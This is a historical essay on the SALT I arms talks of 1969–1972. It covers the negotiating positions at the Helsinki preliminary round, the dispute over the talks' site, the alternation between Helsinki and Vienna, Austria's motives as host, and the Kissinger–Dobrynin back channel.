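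The ban kept the daily press from learning much about the talks. Gereben describes a rush to the notice board in the Marski, where the only news posted was that the American and Soviet negotiators had met for one hour and 35 minutes. Smith had wanted less of a "circus" but got one in Helsinki anyway, though reporters had no access to the talks.

The news agencies could only guess at the calendar. A Reuter report from Helsinki on 8 December, printed in New Zealand by The Press as *Missile Race* (1969), said that two meetings had been held the previous week and three were expected in the next. Rogers had said that the round might go on for two more weeks, but the report mentioned signs that only three or four more sessions would be needed. It also said that the two governments were expected to announce a full conference for early in the new year. Rogers was roughly right about when the round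 would end, but the full conference did not open until 16 April.

The ban was less effective against a weekly magazine with good American sources. TIME's issue of 28 November has several paragraphs on what Smith had told the Soviets in the first sessions. It described the American case at length and the Soviet one mostly in generalities, so the information probably came from the American side. Some of it may have come from briefings before the talks rather than leaks during them. According to the article, Smith's delegation explained that the Safeguard ABM system would protect only missile sites. The delegation's authorised text also listed defence against attacks by smaller nuclear powers and against accidental launches, so either the magazine simplified what the delegates had said or its source had not been in the room.

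The governments did not intend to stay silent indefinitely. Nixon had published his message to Smith on the opening day. On 29 December, a week after the round ended, the White House released the text of a news briefing by Smith and Llewellyn Thompson, another member of the delegation, according to a note to the American Presidency Project's *Message to Ambassador Gerard C. Smith*.

### What the Americans explained

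In his message, Nixon promised that the United States would discuss limits on all offensive and defensive systems and would seek no unilateral advantage. The delegation's detailed instructions were more cautious. *Strategic Considerations*, a State Department telegram to Helsinki, gave the delegates talking points for explaining American strategic thinking, as a foundation for later discussions, and for learning as much as possible about Soviet planning and how seriously the Soviets took arms control. The delegates could not commit the United States to any proposal or reveal its plans for future forces, and they could use only data from unclassified official documents. Above all, they had to avoid giving the impression of "an intelligence fishing expedition", even though they were also supposed to learn about Soviet planning.

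The main idea in the talking points was stability, in two senses. The first was crisis stability. If each country could destroy most of the other's missiles by striking first, each government would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, for fear of losing its missiles if it waited. Neither would gain much by striking first if the missiles on both sides could survive an attack, as those in submarines could. The second was stability in the arms race, which meant that neither country felt it had to start a major new weapons programme to avoid falling behind.

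Defensive weapons could upset both kinds of stability. They could encourage the other side to build more missiles, and they might tempt a country with many interceptors to strike first and then stop the few missiles the other had left. The State Department telegram made this argument while also defending Safeguard. It acknowledged that the need to protect each country from a third, smaller nuclear power complicated the problem. This was a difficulty for the American position because interceptors bought against a small Chinese force would look to Soviet planners like the start of a larger system.

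The delegates were also to argue that uncertainty drove the arms race. New strategic weapons took years to develop, so governments had to order them before they knew what the other side would have. Each side ordered extra weapons as insurance, which the other then had to take into account. The telegram proposed frank discussion as a partial remedy and suggested that it might continue alongside an arms agreement.

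Under one talking point, the American delegates were to ask what the Soviets thought of large differences in throw weight, the weight that each country's missiles could carry, which gives a rough measure of how much damage a missile force could do. The question reflected American worries about the heavy Soviet missiles. TIME reported that the Americans raised the same worry in terms of warheads. They believed the Soviets were developing multiple warheads of about eight megatons each, compared with roughly a third of a megaton for the American ones.

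Besides the talking points, the Americans put forward two kinds of "illustrative" proposals to show what types of agreement were possible. This account comes from an American officer who worked on SALT, in *Debriefing on the SALT Negotiations* (1971), from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency in charge of US spy satellites. The proposals gave the Soviets something specific to react to, and calling them illustrative left the United States free to propose something else when the main talks began.

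### What the Soviets wanted

The Soviets had won the coin toss and spoke first. Their opening statements contained no startling proposals, and TIME had the impression that they were waiting for the Americans to take their turn. So the first outline of an agreement came from the Americans, according to *Suurvaltojen ja sotilasliittojen välisten tärkeimpien aseidenriisuntaneuvottelujen kronologia*, a chronology of arms negotiations by Multamäki, a major on the Finnish General Staff. The outline left mobile ICBMs unrestricted. Mobile missiles are hard for satellites to track, but they are also hard to hit, and Multamäki reads the omission as a sign that the Americans worried about the future safety of missiles in fixed silos. The Americans later proposed to ban mobile ICBMs.

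The Soviets had changed their position on missile defence, which was probably the most encouraging thing the Americans learned in Helsinki. In 1967 Kosygin had told the press that missile defence did not cause the arms race and was only a way of saving lives. Now, Multamäki writes, the Soviet delegation presented three alternatives for limiting missile defence. The United States had spent two years trying to persuade the Soviet government that limits on ABM systems were worth discussing, and the delegations could now discuss how strict those limits should be.

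The Soviets were firmer about inspection. They wanted each country to verify any agreement by its own technical means, chiefly satellites, without inspectors on the ground. They saw American requests for on-site inspection as a way to get spies into Soviet nuclear facilities. Satellite verification was workable for launchers, but as TIME pointed out, a satellite cannot see through a missile's nose cone to count the warheads inside. Refusing inspectors therefore made it much harder to limit MIRVs, whatever the Soviets thought about them.

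The most serious disagreement of the round was over which weapons were "strategic". In November Semenov raised the question of American forward-based systems, the nuclear-armed aircraft that the United States kept at bases in Europe and Asia and on aircraft carriers. In the Soviet view a weapon belonged in SALT if it could reach the other country's territory, whether its owner called it tactical or strategic. Weapons that could not reach it should stay out of the talks. As a principle this sounds fair, but it had very uneven results:

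| Weapon | Could it reach the other superpower? | Under the Soviet definition |
|---|---|---|
| American bomber based in the United States | Yes | Included |
| American nuclear-armed aircraft based near the Soviet Union | Yes | Included |
| Soviet ICBM | Yes | Included |
| Soviet medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe | No | Left out |

The Soviets argued, reasonably, that a bomb dropped on a Soviet city by an aircraft from West Germany would do the same damage as one from Nebraska, and that the Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States. The Americans saw the aircraft as defending allies threatened by Soviet medium-range missiles. Counting the aircraft but not the missiles would have bargained away part of Western Europe's protection without the Europeans present. Multamäki judges that the dispute over these forward-based systems eventually made a comprehensive SALT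 agreement impossible.

### The work programme

The delegations finished on 22 December with a general range of questions for the main negotiation but no limits on any weapon. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Bilateral Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)* (1975) classes the round as a "preliminary exchange of views" and dates the start of the main talks to Vienna the following April. According to FAS, each side came away with a better understanding of the other's views, which was what the American delegation had been instructed to seek.

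The programme covered both offensive and defensive weapons, as Nixon wanted. It did not commit either government to limiting the two together, and it left the status of the forward-based aircraft unsettled. The Americans replaced their illustrative proposals with real ones later, in Vienna.

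## The dispute over moving and the agreement to alternate

While the delegations in Helsinki drew up a work programme for the main talks, they also argued about where to hold them. Smith had White House guidance to refuse Helsinki for any later phase, but the Soviet delegation wanted to stay. Dobrynin said afterwards that Smith had spent two weeks trying to change the Soviet position. By the last Friday of the round, he had made no progress.

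The Soviet position had hardened since October, when Dobrynin suggested to Nixon that the talks could start in Helsinki and go on to Vienna. As late as the end of November, TIME reported a plan to reconvene in January, probably in Vienna or Geneva. It is unclear what changed. Semenov may never have received instructions to leave Helsinki, which suited his government. Or Soviet leaders may have noticed how much the Americans wanted to move and decided to ask for a concession in return, though Dobrynin had not asked for one.

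### The telephone calls of 19 December

On Friday 19 December, three days before the round ended, Kissinger telephoned Nixon about the problem. A footnote to the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* quotes part of the call. Kissinger said Rogers had been reluctant to raise the issue and the Russians had now backed off. He thought that "as a matter of discipline" he ought to call Dobrynin and remind him of the October conversation. Nixon told him to point out that the Americans had given in on Helsinki and to ask why the Soviets should not now accept Vienna. Nixon said the Americans need not seem anxious, but the site ought to be "either Geneva or Vienna".

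Nixon and Kissinger spoke at 7.15 p.m., and Kissinger called Dobrynin at 7.26, according to *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East* in Foreign Relations of the United States. Kissinger told Dobrynin that he had been praising the Soviet delegation's constructive tone, but that the question of the site had now come up. He said Nixon had agreed to Helsinki because he had understood from Dobrynin in October that the talks could start there and move elsewhere. Smith, Kissinger said, was now under the impression that Semenov insisted on Helsinki.

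Kissinger was embellishing the October conversation slightly. The Office of the Historian's record of that meeting contains Dobrynin's suggestion about Vienna, but it does not show Nixon making his consent to Helsinki depend on a later move. Dobrynin did not quibble. He said that he had received a telegram and that the Soviet position had not changed, and he asked whether the Americans wanted Geneva. Kissinger gave a muddled answer, saying "Yes," the president preferred Vienna, "with which we know you have problems". He added that the Americans would consider a compromise between the two governments very constructive. Dobrynin promised to consult Moscow but warned that the next day was a Saturday.

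The Soviet government gave way over the weekend. At dinner on Monday, Dobrynin cited its speed as an example of what the two countries could do in other areas if they understood each other. According to Kissinger's memorandum, Dobrynin contrasted the quick response to Nixon with Smith's two fruitless weeks. He said the president had wanted Geneva and the Soviets had let him have Vienna without his asking.

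This was not quite right, since Kissinger had named Vienna as Nixon's preference. Dobrynin may have misunderstood, because he had asked about Geneva and heard "yes". But his version also made the concession look more generous, and it implied that Kissinger was the man to deal with, since the chief American negotiator had failed in Helsinki to settle what Kissinger and Dobrynin settled in a few minutes by telephone. A week later the two men agreed to meet regularly in private. Dobrynin had suggested putting SALT very high on their agenda, according to the Office of the Historian's record of 29 December, and Moscow had told him to take matters of high policy to Kissinger and routine ones to the State Department. They might well have begun these meetings anyway, but settling the dispute over the site had given them a recent success to build on.

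In September, Waldheim had feared that Soviet displeasure with Austria would prevent Vienna from hosting the talks, and in December Kissinger evidently still believed that the Soviets had some difficulty with the city. If the difficulty had been serious, the Soviets could have chosen Geneva, which Nixon was willing to accept. They chose Vienna instead, so by December their objection was either weak or gone.

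### What the closing communiqué settled

Smith and Semenov signed a joint communiqué in Helsinki on 22 December. It set the next session for 16 April 1970 in Vienna, according to the summary of CBS Evening News' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) / New Talks* (1969). Smith told reporters that it would be months before the delegations returned to Helsinki.

The session after Vienna would therefore probably be in Helsinki, but no date had been set. Smith's remark shows that he assumed the talks would return there, so the Americans had dropped their refusal to go back. In his memoir Smith wrote only that "later we had to compromise", without explaining when or how. The compromise probably came in December, when the Soviets were giving up their own demand to stay in Helsinki.

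The Americans got the city they wanted, but the Soviets seem to have chosen the date. Kissinger told Nixon on 24 December that "their choosing April 16" fitted a worrying explanation for the Soviets' sudden eagerness to talk, which was that they might be preparing to attack China in the spring and want good relations with the United States while they did it. He compared this to the invasion of Czechoslovakia, which had come just as the two governments were arranging the first arms talks. Five days later Dobrynin, who had not been asked about the date, told Kissinger that the Soviet government would decide how to proceed with SALT during February and March. That alone would explain an April opening, and the feared attack on China did not happen.

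In 1969 the governments agreed on one move and an undated return. They did not adopt Waldheim's idea of six months in each city, or any other plan for the whole negotiation. Alternation became a pattern only when the delegations returned to Helsinki in November 1970 and to Vienna in March 1971. By then each government could expect its turn, and neither had much reason to change the order.

### The calendar

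The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the State Department's SALT documents lists the seven sessions in order, with the cities alternating throughout. The dates of the first two sessions, except the closing day in Vienna, are in the accounts of the preliminary round and the Vienna opening. The other dates below are those usually given in histories of the talks. The day counts include both the opening and closing days.

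| Session | City | Opened | Closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helsinki | 17 November 1969 | 22 December 1969 | 36 |
| 2 | Vienna | 16 April 1970 | 14 August 1970 | 121 |
| 3 | Helsinki | 2 November 1970 | 18 December 1970 | 47 |
| 4 | Vienna | 15 March 1971 | 28 May 1971 | 75 |
| 5 | Helsinki | 8 July 1971 | 24 September 1971 | 79 |
| 6 | Vienna | 15 November 1971 | 4 February 1972 | 82 |
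| 7 | Helsinki | 28 March 1972 | 26 May 1972 | 60 |
| **Total** | **Helsinki** | | | **222** |
| **Total** | **Vienna** | | | **278** |

Helsinki hosted four sessions and Vienna three, but the delegations spent 56 more days in Vienna. Sessions averaged 13 weeks in Vienna and eight weeks in Helsinki. Most of the difference comes from the second session, held in Vienna, which lasted four months and was by far the longest. Without the preliminary round, which both governments had meant to be short, Helsinki's total falls to 186 days.

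The talks alternated between the cities regardless of the weather, despite Smith's objections to Helsinki in winter. Two of the four Helsinki sessions fell in November and December, the darkest part of the Finnish year, while the delegations spent the first half of the summer of 1970 in Vienna. Under strict alternation, neither government could easily ask for the better season.

Several sources give dates or places that do not fit this calendar. In the Office of the Historian's *SALT I, 1969–1972*, the chapter on the second session is headed 18 April to 13 August 1970, which would make the session three days shorter. These are probably the dates of the chapter's first and last documents. The previous chapter ends at 15 April, so neither chapter's dates include the opening day. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs dates the opening to 16 April, and Reuters' *UNITED STATES DELEGATION ARRIVES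 FOR STRATEGIC ARMS LIMITATION TALKS* (1970) puts the Americans' arrival in Vienna two days earlier.

The delegations were still in Vienna in January 1972, with a session in Helsinki to come. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a summary of the agreements, puts the end of the talks in that month, probably by mistake, but correctly dates the signing to 26 May.

The most persistent error is to include Geneva as a third host city. The Office of the Historian's introduction to its SALT volume refers to rounds that alternated among Helsinki, Geneva and Vienna, but the volume's own index lists no Geneva session for SALT I. The most likely cause is confusion with SALT II, the second series of talks, which did meet in Geneva. The two are easy to confuse because the index uses "SALT II (Vienna)" for the second session of the first series, held in 1970, more than two years before the SALT II negotiations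 began.

### What alternation cost

Edward Rowny, a general who was the US military representative in SALT II, recalled the changes of city as "a logistic headache" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*. The complaint is believable, but he gave no figures and is not a very reliable witness on this point, because he also listed Geneva among the sites of SALT I.

Travel was probably a smaller part of the extra burden than the buildings, because the delegations went home between sessions anyway and would have made about as many journeys to a single fixed city. At a permanent site, the Americans could have left their safes, cipher machines and files in guarded rooms between sessions. Because the talks alternated, they had to equip both embassies or carry equipment between them, and then find offices and housing for the staff again. They also returned to each city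 after several months away, so security officers would have had to recheck any rooms that other people had used in the meantime.

Office space was probably a bigger problem in Helsinki than in Vienna, judging from the cramped American embassy in the first round. A government that expects to leave in two months, without knowing exactly when it will return, has less reason to rent or build something better than one that expects to stay for years. The uncertainty also affected people's lives. When Smith and his wife arrived in Vienna in April 1970, nobody could have told them that they would be there until the middle of August.

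### What it gave

The long intervals between sessions were useful to both governments. The talks lasted 922 days from the first opening to the signing in Moscow, and the delegations were not in session for 422 of them. The six recesses averaged ten weeks. The longest, before the first Vienna session, lasted 114 days, and the shortest, in June and early July 1971, lasted 40.

American officials used the recesses between sessions to decide what they would say next. The Office of the Historian's index groups documents from these months as preparations for particular sessions, and it includes National Security Council meetings before five of the six later sessions. The Verification Panel met before the third. At or near the end of each recess, a presidential decision memorandum set out instructions for the delegation. The Soviet side also needed time. Dobrynin told Kissinger that experts from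 various ministries, including financial ones, commented on Soviet SALT proposals, and that no Soviet office specialised in disarmament as such.

Alternation was only partly responsible for this. Delegations can also adjourn and go home from a fixed site, and Nixon sometimes issued new instructions in the middle of sessions, as in the summer of 1970. But changing cities makes the break definite. Delegations that have to empty their offices and leave the country cannot easily extend a session a week at a time in the hope that the other side will give way, although the four months in Vienna suggest that the difficulty was manageable.

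The firmer benefit was that the two governments no longer had to argue about the site. In 1969 this had taken them from May to October for one session, and then a fortnight of Smith's time and a call from the White House for another. Game theorists describe such a dispute as a coordination problem with conflicting preferences. Suppose that a session in its preferred city is worth 2 to a government, a session in the other city 1, and no session 0:

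| | Value to the United States | Value to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Always Vienna | 2 | 1 |
| Always Helsinki | 1 | 2 |
| Alternating | 1.5 on average | 1.5 on average |
| No agreement on a site | 0 | 0 |

Each government would rather meet in the other's preferred city than not meet at all. Each can therefore hold out for its own choice, believing the other will give in, and if both do so, the talks stop. The total value of the meetings is 3 whenever they take place, so alternation does not increase it, but it does divide it evenly. Once both governments expect the pattern to continue, they have no new occasion to hold out.

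The numbers are only illustrative and probably exaggerate how much the Soviets cared. Dobrynin had told Nixon that the site made no great difference. The Americans cared more, and for them the main benefit of alternating was that Helsinki would not become the permanent seat, which Smith recalled in his memoir as one of his worries about the city. Alternation also protected the Soviets against a permanent seat in Vienna, which Nixon preferred and where the talks eventually spent more days.

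The delegations changed cities six times in two and a half years, always in the expected order. Either government could have refused to go to the less convenient city when that city's turn came, perhaps during a crisis, to put pressure on the other. Neither did, which suggests that both thought the choice of city too minor to risk the talks over.

### Whether progress followed the city

Important stages of the talks took place in both cities. In Helsinki in 1969, the delegations explored each other's views. Nixon wrote in *Message to Ambassador Gerard C. Smith, Chief of the United States Delegation* that Smith's new instructions for the next session, in Vienna, would let him go beyond general explorations, and the Americans made their first real proposals there. In Helsinki in December 1970, the Soviets formally proposed the separate ABM agreement that Garrity and Mahan describe, which the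 Americans did not want. The delegations were in Vienna when the two governments announced a compromise in May 1971, and in Helsinki when they finished the agreements a year later. However, Kissinger and Dobrynin had settled much of the substance in Washington.

Supporters of either city could make a case for it. Helsinki hosted the first and last sessions, but because the talks began there and the cities took strict turns, any odd number of sessions would have ended there. If Nixon and the Soviet leaders had needed one more session to reach agreement, the delegations would have finished their work in Vienna, so the location of the last session doesn't show that Helsinki had a special atmosphere.

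The State Department's volume on the talks also organizes its chapters by stage of the negotiation rather than by city. The chapter on the period from stalemate to breakthrough runs from August 1970 to May 1971 and covers one session in Helsinki and another in Vienna. Another, "Narrowing the Issues," starts before the sixth session, in Vienna, and ends three weeks into the seventh, in Helsinki. The terms the two governments were willing to accept changed between these periods.

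Seven sessions are too few to detect any effect the city may have had. If the sessions were ranked by how much the delegations achieved, the three in Vienna could fall among the seven places in 35 different ways. If the city made no difference and every order were equally likely, the Vienna sessions would take the top three places once in 35 times, and the Helsinki sessions would take the top four equally often. A ranking that completely favoured one city or the other would therefore occur about 6 per cent of the time, and the real record is far more mixed than that.

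The sessions also differed in ways unrelated to their location. Later sessions could build on earlier ones, and a summit scheduled for 1972 put pressure on the last. The delegations were able to keep working towards an agreement while moving repeatedly between two neutral capitals, but the record does not show whether they would have finished sooner by staying in one city.

### The move to Geneva

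The two governments gave up alternation when SALT II began in Geneva in November 1972. A memorandum of 18 December in the CIA's *SALT* (1972), headed "SALT Two Session I", records a 25-minute conversation at the Soviet mission there. Two of the Americans present, Philip Farley and Raymond Garthoff, had worked on SALT I, as had the Soviet official Oleg Grinevsky. The subjects again included American forward-based aircraft, which had divided the delegations since their first weeks in Helsinki.

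Only Rowny directly stated a motive. He said that moving had become such a nuisance that "the two sides settled on one meeting place". The talks stayed in Geneva for SALT II and for START, the 1980s negotiations on reducing strategic weapons. Rowny took part in both, so he was well placed to know why the arrangement lasted. He is a weaker source on why the governments adopted it in 1972 because, judging by his account of the sites, he did not remember SALT I accurately.

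Helsinki may also have been busy with a larger meeting. In the same November, ambassadors began preparing the European security conference at Dipoli, just outside the city, according to a chronology from King's College London. Finland had offered in 1969 to host that conference, and it now needed the same hotels, officials and communications that SALT would have required. But nobody involved is on record as giving this as a reason, and it would not explain why the delegations did not meet in Vienna, which would still have been available.

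Rogers had argued against Geneva in 1969 because it was crowded, and it did not become less crowded afterward. The main working stage of the European security conference moved there in September 1973 and stayed until July 1975, while the SALT II delegations were also using the city. The two governments probably now expected a different kind of negotiation. In 1969 they did not know whether the talks would survive their first round, but by late 1972 they were preparing for years of work, for which a permanent office was more useful than alternating between each side's preferred city.

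## Vienna as the second host, 1970–1972

On 31 March 1969 Nixon received the Austrian chancellor, Josef Klaus, who was in Washington for former president Eisenhower's funeral. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Nixon fondly recalled his visits to Austria. On the first, in December 1956, he had toured camps for refugees from Hungary, where Soviet troops had just crushed an uprising. He told Klaus that the Austrians' generosity had greatly impressed him, and that their "mediating role" between the communist bloc and the free countries made Austria important despite its size.

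Soviet leaders had seen the same relief effort as a hostile act. Graf-Steiner and Ruggenthaler write that it exposed Austria to the charge of supporting "Horthy fascists", a reference to Miklós Horthy, who ruled Hungary during most of the Second World War. The Soviet Foreign Ministry summoned the Austrian ambassador several times. Thirteen years later, Hungary was still a major reason for Nixon's fondness for Vienna and Soviet coolness towards it.

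### A neutral that leaned west

Nixon preferred Vienna partly for personal reasons. In April 1972, while planning his trip to the Moscow summit, he told Kissinger by telephone that he did not want to rest in the Azores or at a Spanish base, and that Switzerland posed a problem. Austria, he said, was "not allied to us or the Russians", its ambassador was a friend from the time of the refugees, and its people loved Americans. He stopped in Salzburg from 20 to 22 May. The call came long after the dispute over the SALT site, but his attachment to Austria was obviously older. Smith's case was more practical and consisted mostly of objections to Helsinki.

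Gereben, writing from Helsinki in December 1969, thought that Finland was more neutral towards the East and Austria towards the West. He attributed the difference to fear, since the Finns had a long border with the Soviet Union and had lost several wars to Russian armies. The Austrians were less afraid. When Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, Austria protested as loudly as any Western government and took in refugees. Gereben reported that Moscow and Prague were still so angry that they had forced a football match between Czechoslovakia and Hungary to move from Vienna, roughly midway between the two teams' capitals, to Marseille.

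He concluded that the Soviets had wanted Helsinki to keep the talks out of Vienna. That goes too far, because Dobrynin had suggested Vienna for the next phase six weeks before Gereben's article reached New York. But the match suggests that the ill-feeling Waldheim had described to Rogers in September was real and had not faded by the winter.

Austria and the Soviet Union also had a slower-moving dispute over trade. Austria wanted an association with the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, and Waldheim told Rogers at the same meeting that Austrian exports to the EEC were growing. West Germany was the EEC's largest economy, and the State Treaty forbade any union between Austria and Germany. Soviet officials therefore argued that closer ties to the EEC would violate both the treaty and Austria's neutrality.

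### What had changed by April 1970

Very little had changed in Austria between August and 22 December 1969, when the Helsinki communiqué named Vienna. Klaus was still chancellor, the press was just as free to criticise the Soviet Union, and the government still wanted an association with the EEC. Kreisky's Socialists won the most seats in the election of 1 March 1970, but the two superpowers had already chosen Vienna.

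The better explanation is that Soviet leaders thought they could use Austria's wish to host conferences. On 17 April 1970, the day after SALT opened in Vienna, the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, reviewed relations with Austria because a new government was about to take office there. According to Graf-Steiner and Ruggenthaler, who draw on Graf-Steiner's study of the same year, the Politburo saw great political and military value in Austrian neutrality and wanted to keep "harmful" influences away from it. It worried most about Austria's economic dependence on the EEC, particularly on West Germany.

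It adopted several remedies. The Soviet Union and its allies were to expand trade with Austria, which in 1968 had become the first Western country to take Soviet natural gas. Soviet officials were to keep insisting that neutrality ruled out closer ties with the EEC, although the Politburo noted internally that this argument had no real legal basis. They were also to make more active use of the Austrian government's interest in hosting international negotiations, congresses and organisations in Vienna. The stated purpose was to influence Austrian policy and strengthen the country's neutrality.

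If conferences were a reward, Soviet leaders could also withhold them. This would explain why they were silent when the Austrians asked about SALT in 1969, and why they gave way so easily in December. Accepting Vienna satisfied Nixon, required little of them, and gave the Austrians something they would want again. The evidence is indirect, because the Politburo met almost four months after Vienna was chosen and its decision concerned conferences in general. But the instruction to use Austria's interest "more actively" implies that Soviet officials were already using it to some extent.

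The policy also suited the way Soviet leaders liked to present Austria. In *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?* (2011), Mueller describes how they used their relations with Austria to show the benefits a Western state could expect from declaring itself neutral. Austrian leaders were careful to avoid the obligations that Soviet doctrine attached to neutrality. But Austria would have been a poor example of those benefits if it had never hosted an important conference, regardless of what its newspapers wrote about Czechoslovakia.

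Relations continued to improve once the talks were under way. The State Treaty prohibited Austria from having guided missiles, and in 1964 the Soviet government had refused to interpret it as allowing short-range defensive ones. After the new foreign minister, Rudolf Kirchschläger, visited Moscow in early 1971, the Austrians believed that the Soviet government would now agree to this interpretation, Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that May. But they did not ask for its agreement in writing because they feared the request would backfire.

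### The opening at the Belvedere

Smith landed in Vienna on 14 April 1970 and said his delegation had some "very definite" proposals to discuss. On the same day Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, called the prospects for the talks favourable if the American government could overcome domestic pressure to continue the arms race.

The police presence in Vienna was much heavier. According to *Time*, one Vienna newspaper warned that many agents were coming, and plainclothes officers took up posts throughout the city to watch them. A special police team searched the sewers for bombs. The magazine compared this with *The Third Man*, the 1949 film about the black market in occupied Vienna, which ends with a chase through the same sewers.

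The ceremony on 16 April took place in the Belvedere, a baroque palace. Waldheim met Smith and Semenov at the main doorway and took them both by the arm. A press photograph in CVCE's *SALT Conference on Disarmament (Vienna, 1970)* shows him at the centre of the podium, welcoming the delegations. In *SALT Negotiations in Vienna*, a diary entry written in Innsbruck that day, Lanzinger (1970) describes a relaxed and friendly mood in the palace's Hall of Mirrors.

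The four powers had signed the State Treaty in the same palace. Lanzinger noted that Smith, Semenov and the Austrians all recalled this. Nixon did too, in a message to Smith printed by the American Presidency Project, in which he also thanked Austria for the arrangements. The building served the hosts well because it reminded both delegations of a negotiation in which their governments had reached an agreement that led to Austria's independence. Finland had no comparable site, since it had signed its own treaty in Moscow, with the Soviet Union alone.

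Klaus's government had prepared the opening but left office during the session. Kreisky became chancellor on 21 April, five days after the ceremony, and Kirchschläger replaced Waldheim. Nothing suggests that the change disturbed the talks. The handover was easier because the host's duties were limited to protocol, policing and hospitality, and because Kreisky had promoted Vienna as a meeting place since his own time as foreign minister.

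The Belvedere was used for ceremonies. The delegations probably held their working meetings in the two embassies, as they had in Helsinki, but reports of the opening do not describe those rooms. When the session ended on 14 August, Reuters filmed Smith and Semenov signing a document before an audience. Smith said the work in Vienna should provide "a sound basis" for the next phase in Helsinki.

The Austrian government also entertained the delegations lavishly. In the spring of 1971 it took 146 delegates and wives to the province of Carinthia for a weekend, on a special train with private compartments, dining cars and a dance band. Time, which described the outing, reported that the negotiators had met 68 times since the talks began. That is about one meeting for every four days in session, which left the delegates plenty of time to talk outside the formal meetings. It is unknown whether anyone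 discussed missiles on the train, but the excursion let the two sides mix without either having to invite the other.

### What Austria hoped to gain

Kreisky had called his approach "active neutrality" since becoming foreign minister in 1959. Graf-Steiner and Ruggenthaler sum up his motto as "good foreign policy = good security policy". Austria could not defend itself against either alliance, but a government thinking of violating Austrian neutrality might hesitate if Vienna was full of international officials and useful to everyone as a meeting place. The International Atomic Energy Agency had been there since 1957. Waldheim had taken a similar approach under Klaus.

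The talks gave Austria recognition as a neutral go-between, which its leaders valued, but little information about what the delegations discussed. On 23 July 1971, a week after Nixon announced that he would visit China, Foreign Minister Kirchschläger told the American ambassador, John Humes, that he was worried about the Soviet reaction. He assumed that the Americans had used SALT to prepare the Soviets for the new policy, and feared that the talks might suffer if they had not. Humes told him nothing beyond what was public.

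Hosting did not make Austria more obedient to the Americans either. In October 1971 Rogers sent Kreisky an urgent message asking for Austria's vote at the United Nations, where the Americans were trying to prevent the expulsion of the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan. He appealed to friendship and the importance of the vote but did not mention the talks. Before Humes could see the chancellor, Kirchschläger announced that Austria would support the rival resolution to give China's seat to Peking and would abstain on the American procedural motion. The motion failed by 55 votes to 59. Three weeks later the SALT delegations returned to Vienna on schedule.

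Kreisky's larger aim was to bring part of the European security conference to Vienna. He promoted the city to one foreign leader after another as an excellently equipped site, and he was bitterly disappointed when Geneva was chosen alongside Helsinki. Vienna instead received the negotiations on troop reductions in Europe. These were between the two alliances, and the neutral states had no say in them, so Austria again hosted talks in which it took no part.

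### Vienna and Helsinki compared

The distances below are in a straight line.

| | Helsinki | Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| From Moscow | about 890 km | about 1,670 km |
| From Washington | about 6,930 km | about 7,120 km |
| Nearest large city under communist rule | Tallinn, about 80 km | Bratislava, about 55 km |
| Opening ceremony | State banquet hall | Belvedere Palace |
| Known press facilities | Press centre with 40 telephones and 40 teletypes | No comparable description |
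| Known security measures | American delegation's own precautions | Plainclothes police, search of the sewers |
| Host's next diplomatic aim | The European security conference | A stage of the same conference |

Vienna was farther than Helsinki from both Washington and Moscow. The difference hardly mattered to the Americans, who had to cross the Atlantic in any case, but it nearly doubled the journey from Moscow. Smith complained that Helsinki lay at Leningrad's back door, and it was indeed more convenient for the Soviet delegation. His complaint was weaker as an argument about exposure to the Soviet bloc, since Vienna was less than an hour's drive from Czechoslovakia.

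There is no sign that secret communications worked better in one city than in the other. In both, Smith had official telegrams and a private line to the White House. On 20 May 1970 he cabled from Vienna for more flexible instructions, and Kissinger's staff passed the request on two days later. Smith went back to Washington in about late June for a meeting at the White House, and Kissinger sent him a private message at the beginning of July. All of this appears in the U.S. State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, a chapter of 30 documents on weapons, instructions and Kissinger's meetings with Dobrynin. Historians will have to look in Austrian archives to learn what the Austrians provided or what it cost them.

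The espionage risk is harder to compare. There are declassified papers on the incident that the CIA reported in Helsinki. No similar file on Vienna has come to light, but the reason could as easily be that censors have withheld it as that Soviet agents did nothing similar there. Viennese newspapers and police clearly expected spies. On the available evidence, the Americans preferred Vienna more because they trusted the Austrians than because of any proof that the city was safer.

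The negotiators set the rules for the press, so the rules were the same in Helsinki and Vienna. The host could influence only how comfortable journalists were while they waited. Gereben's low opinion of Austrian facilities dates from four months before Vienna first hosted the talks, and no reporter left an equally detailed account of working conditions there.

Soviet motives for choosing Vienna are better documented than those for choosing Helsinki, because the Politburo decision of April 1970 is available and nothing comparable is available for Helsinki. The decision also helps to explain why the two hosts' ambitions turned out so differently. In the spring of 1969, the Soviet Union and its allies had pressed both Austria and Finland to promote the European security conference. Austria held back because, as Waldheim told Rogers, the idea seemed so vague, and it put its effort into winning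 SALT. By the time Kreisky began to campaign for the conference, Finland had been its sponsor for a year.

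## The Washington back channel and the last round in Helsinki

Kissinger and Dobrynin had ended the dispute over the site by telephone in December 1969. In June 1970 they met on the presidential yacht and discussed the terms of an arms agreement. Kissinger reported to Nixon that the Soviets took a limited agreement to mean one that restricted ABM systems to defence against third countries. According to the U.S. State Department, Nixon wrote "very significant! China." beside that sentence in the report.

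Hardly anyone else in the American government knew what the two men discussed. Even Sonnenfeldt, who was on Kissinger's staff, had threatened to resign that April because Kissinger was excluding him from SALT preparations. When Kissinger's staff drafted a private message to Smith in July, an aide noted that it contained "very few details" and that Kissinger apparently saw no need for more.

### The offer of January 1971

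By the end of 1970 the official talks were stuck over the Soviet proposal to limit the agreement to ABMs. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy with a compromise, which Garrity and Mahan describe. The United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union kept negotiating on offensive weapons and did not start building new ICBM launchers in the meantime. The Americans would make a proposal on submarine missiles later. Nixon and the Soviet leaders would record the bargain in an exchange of letters, and the delegations would work out the details. If all went well, the leaders would sign the results in Moscow that autumn.

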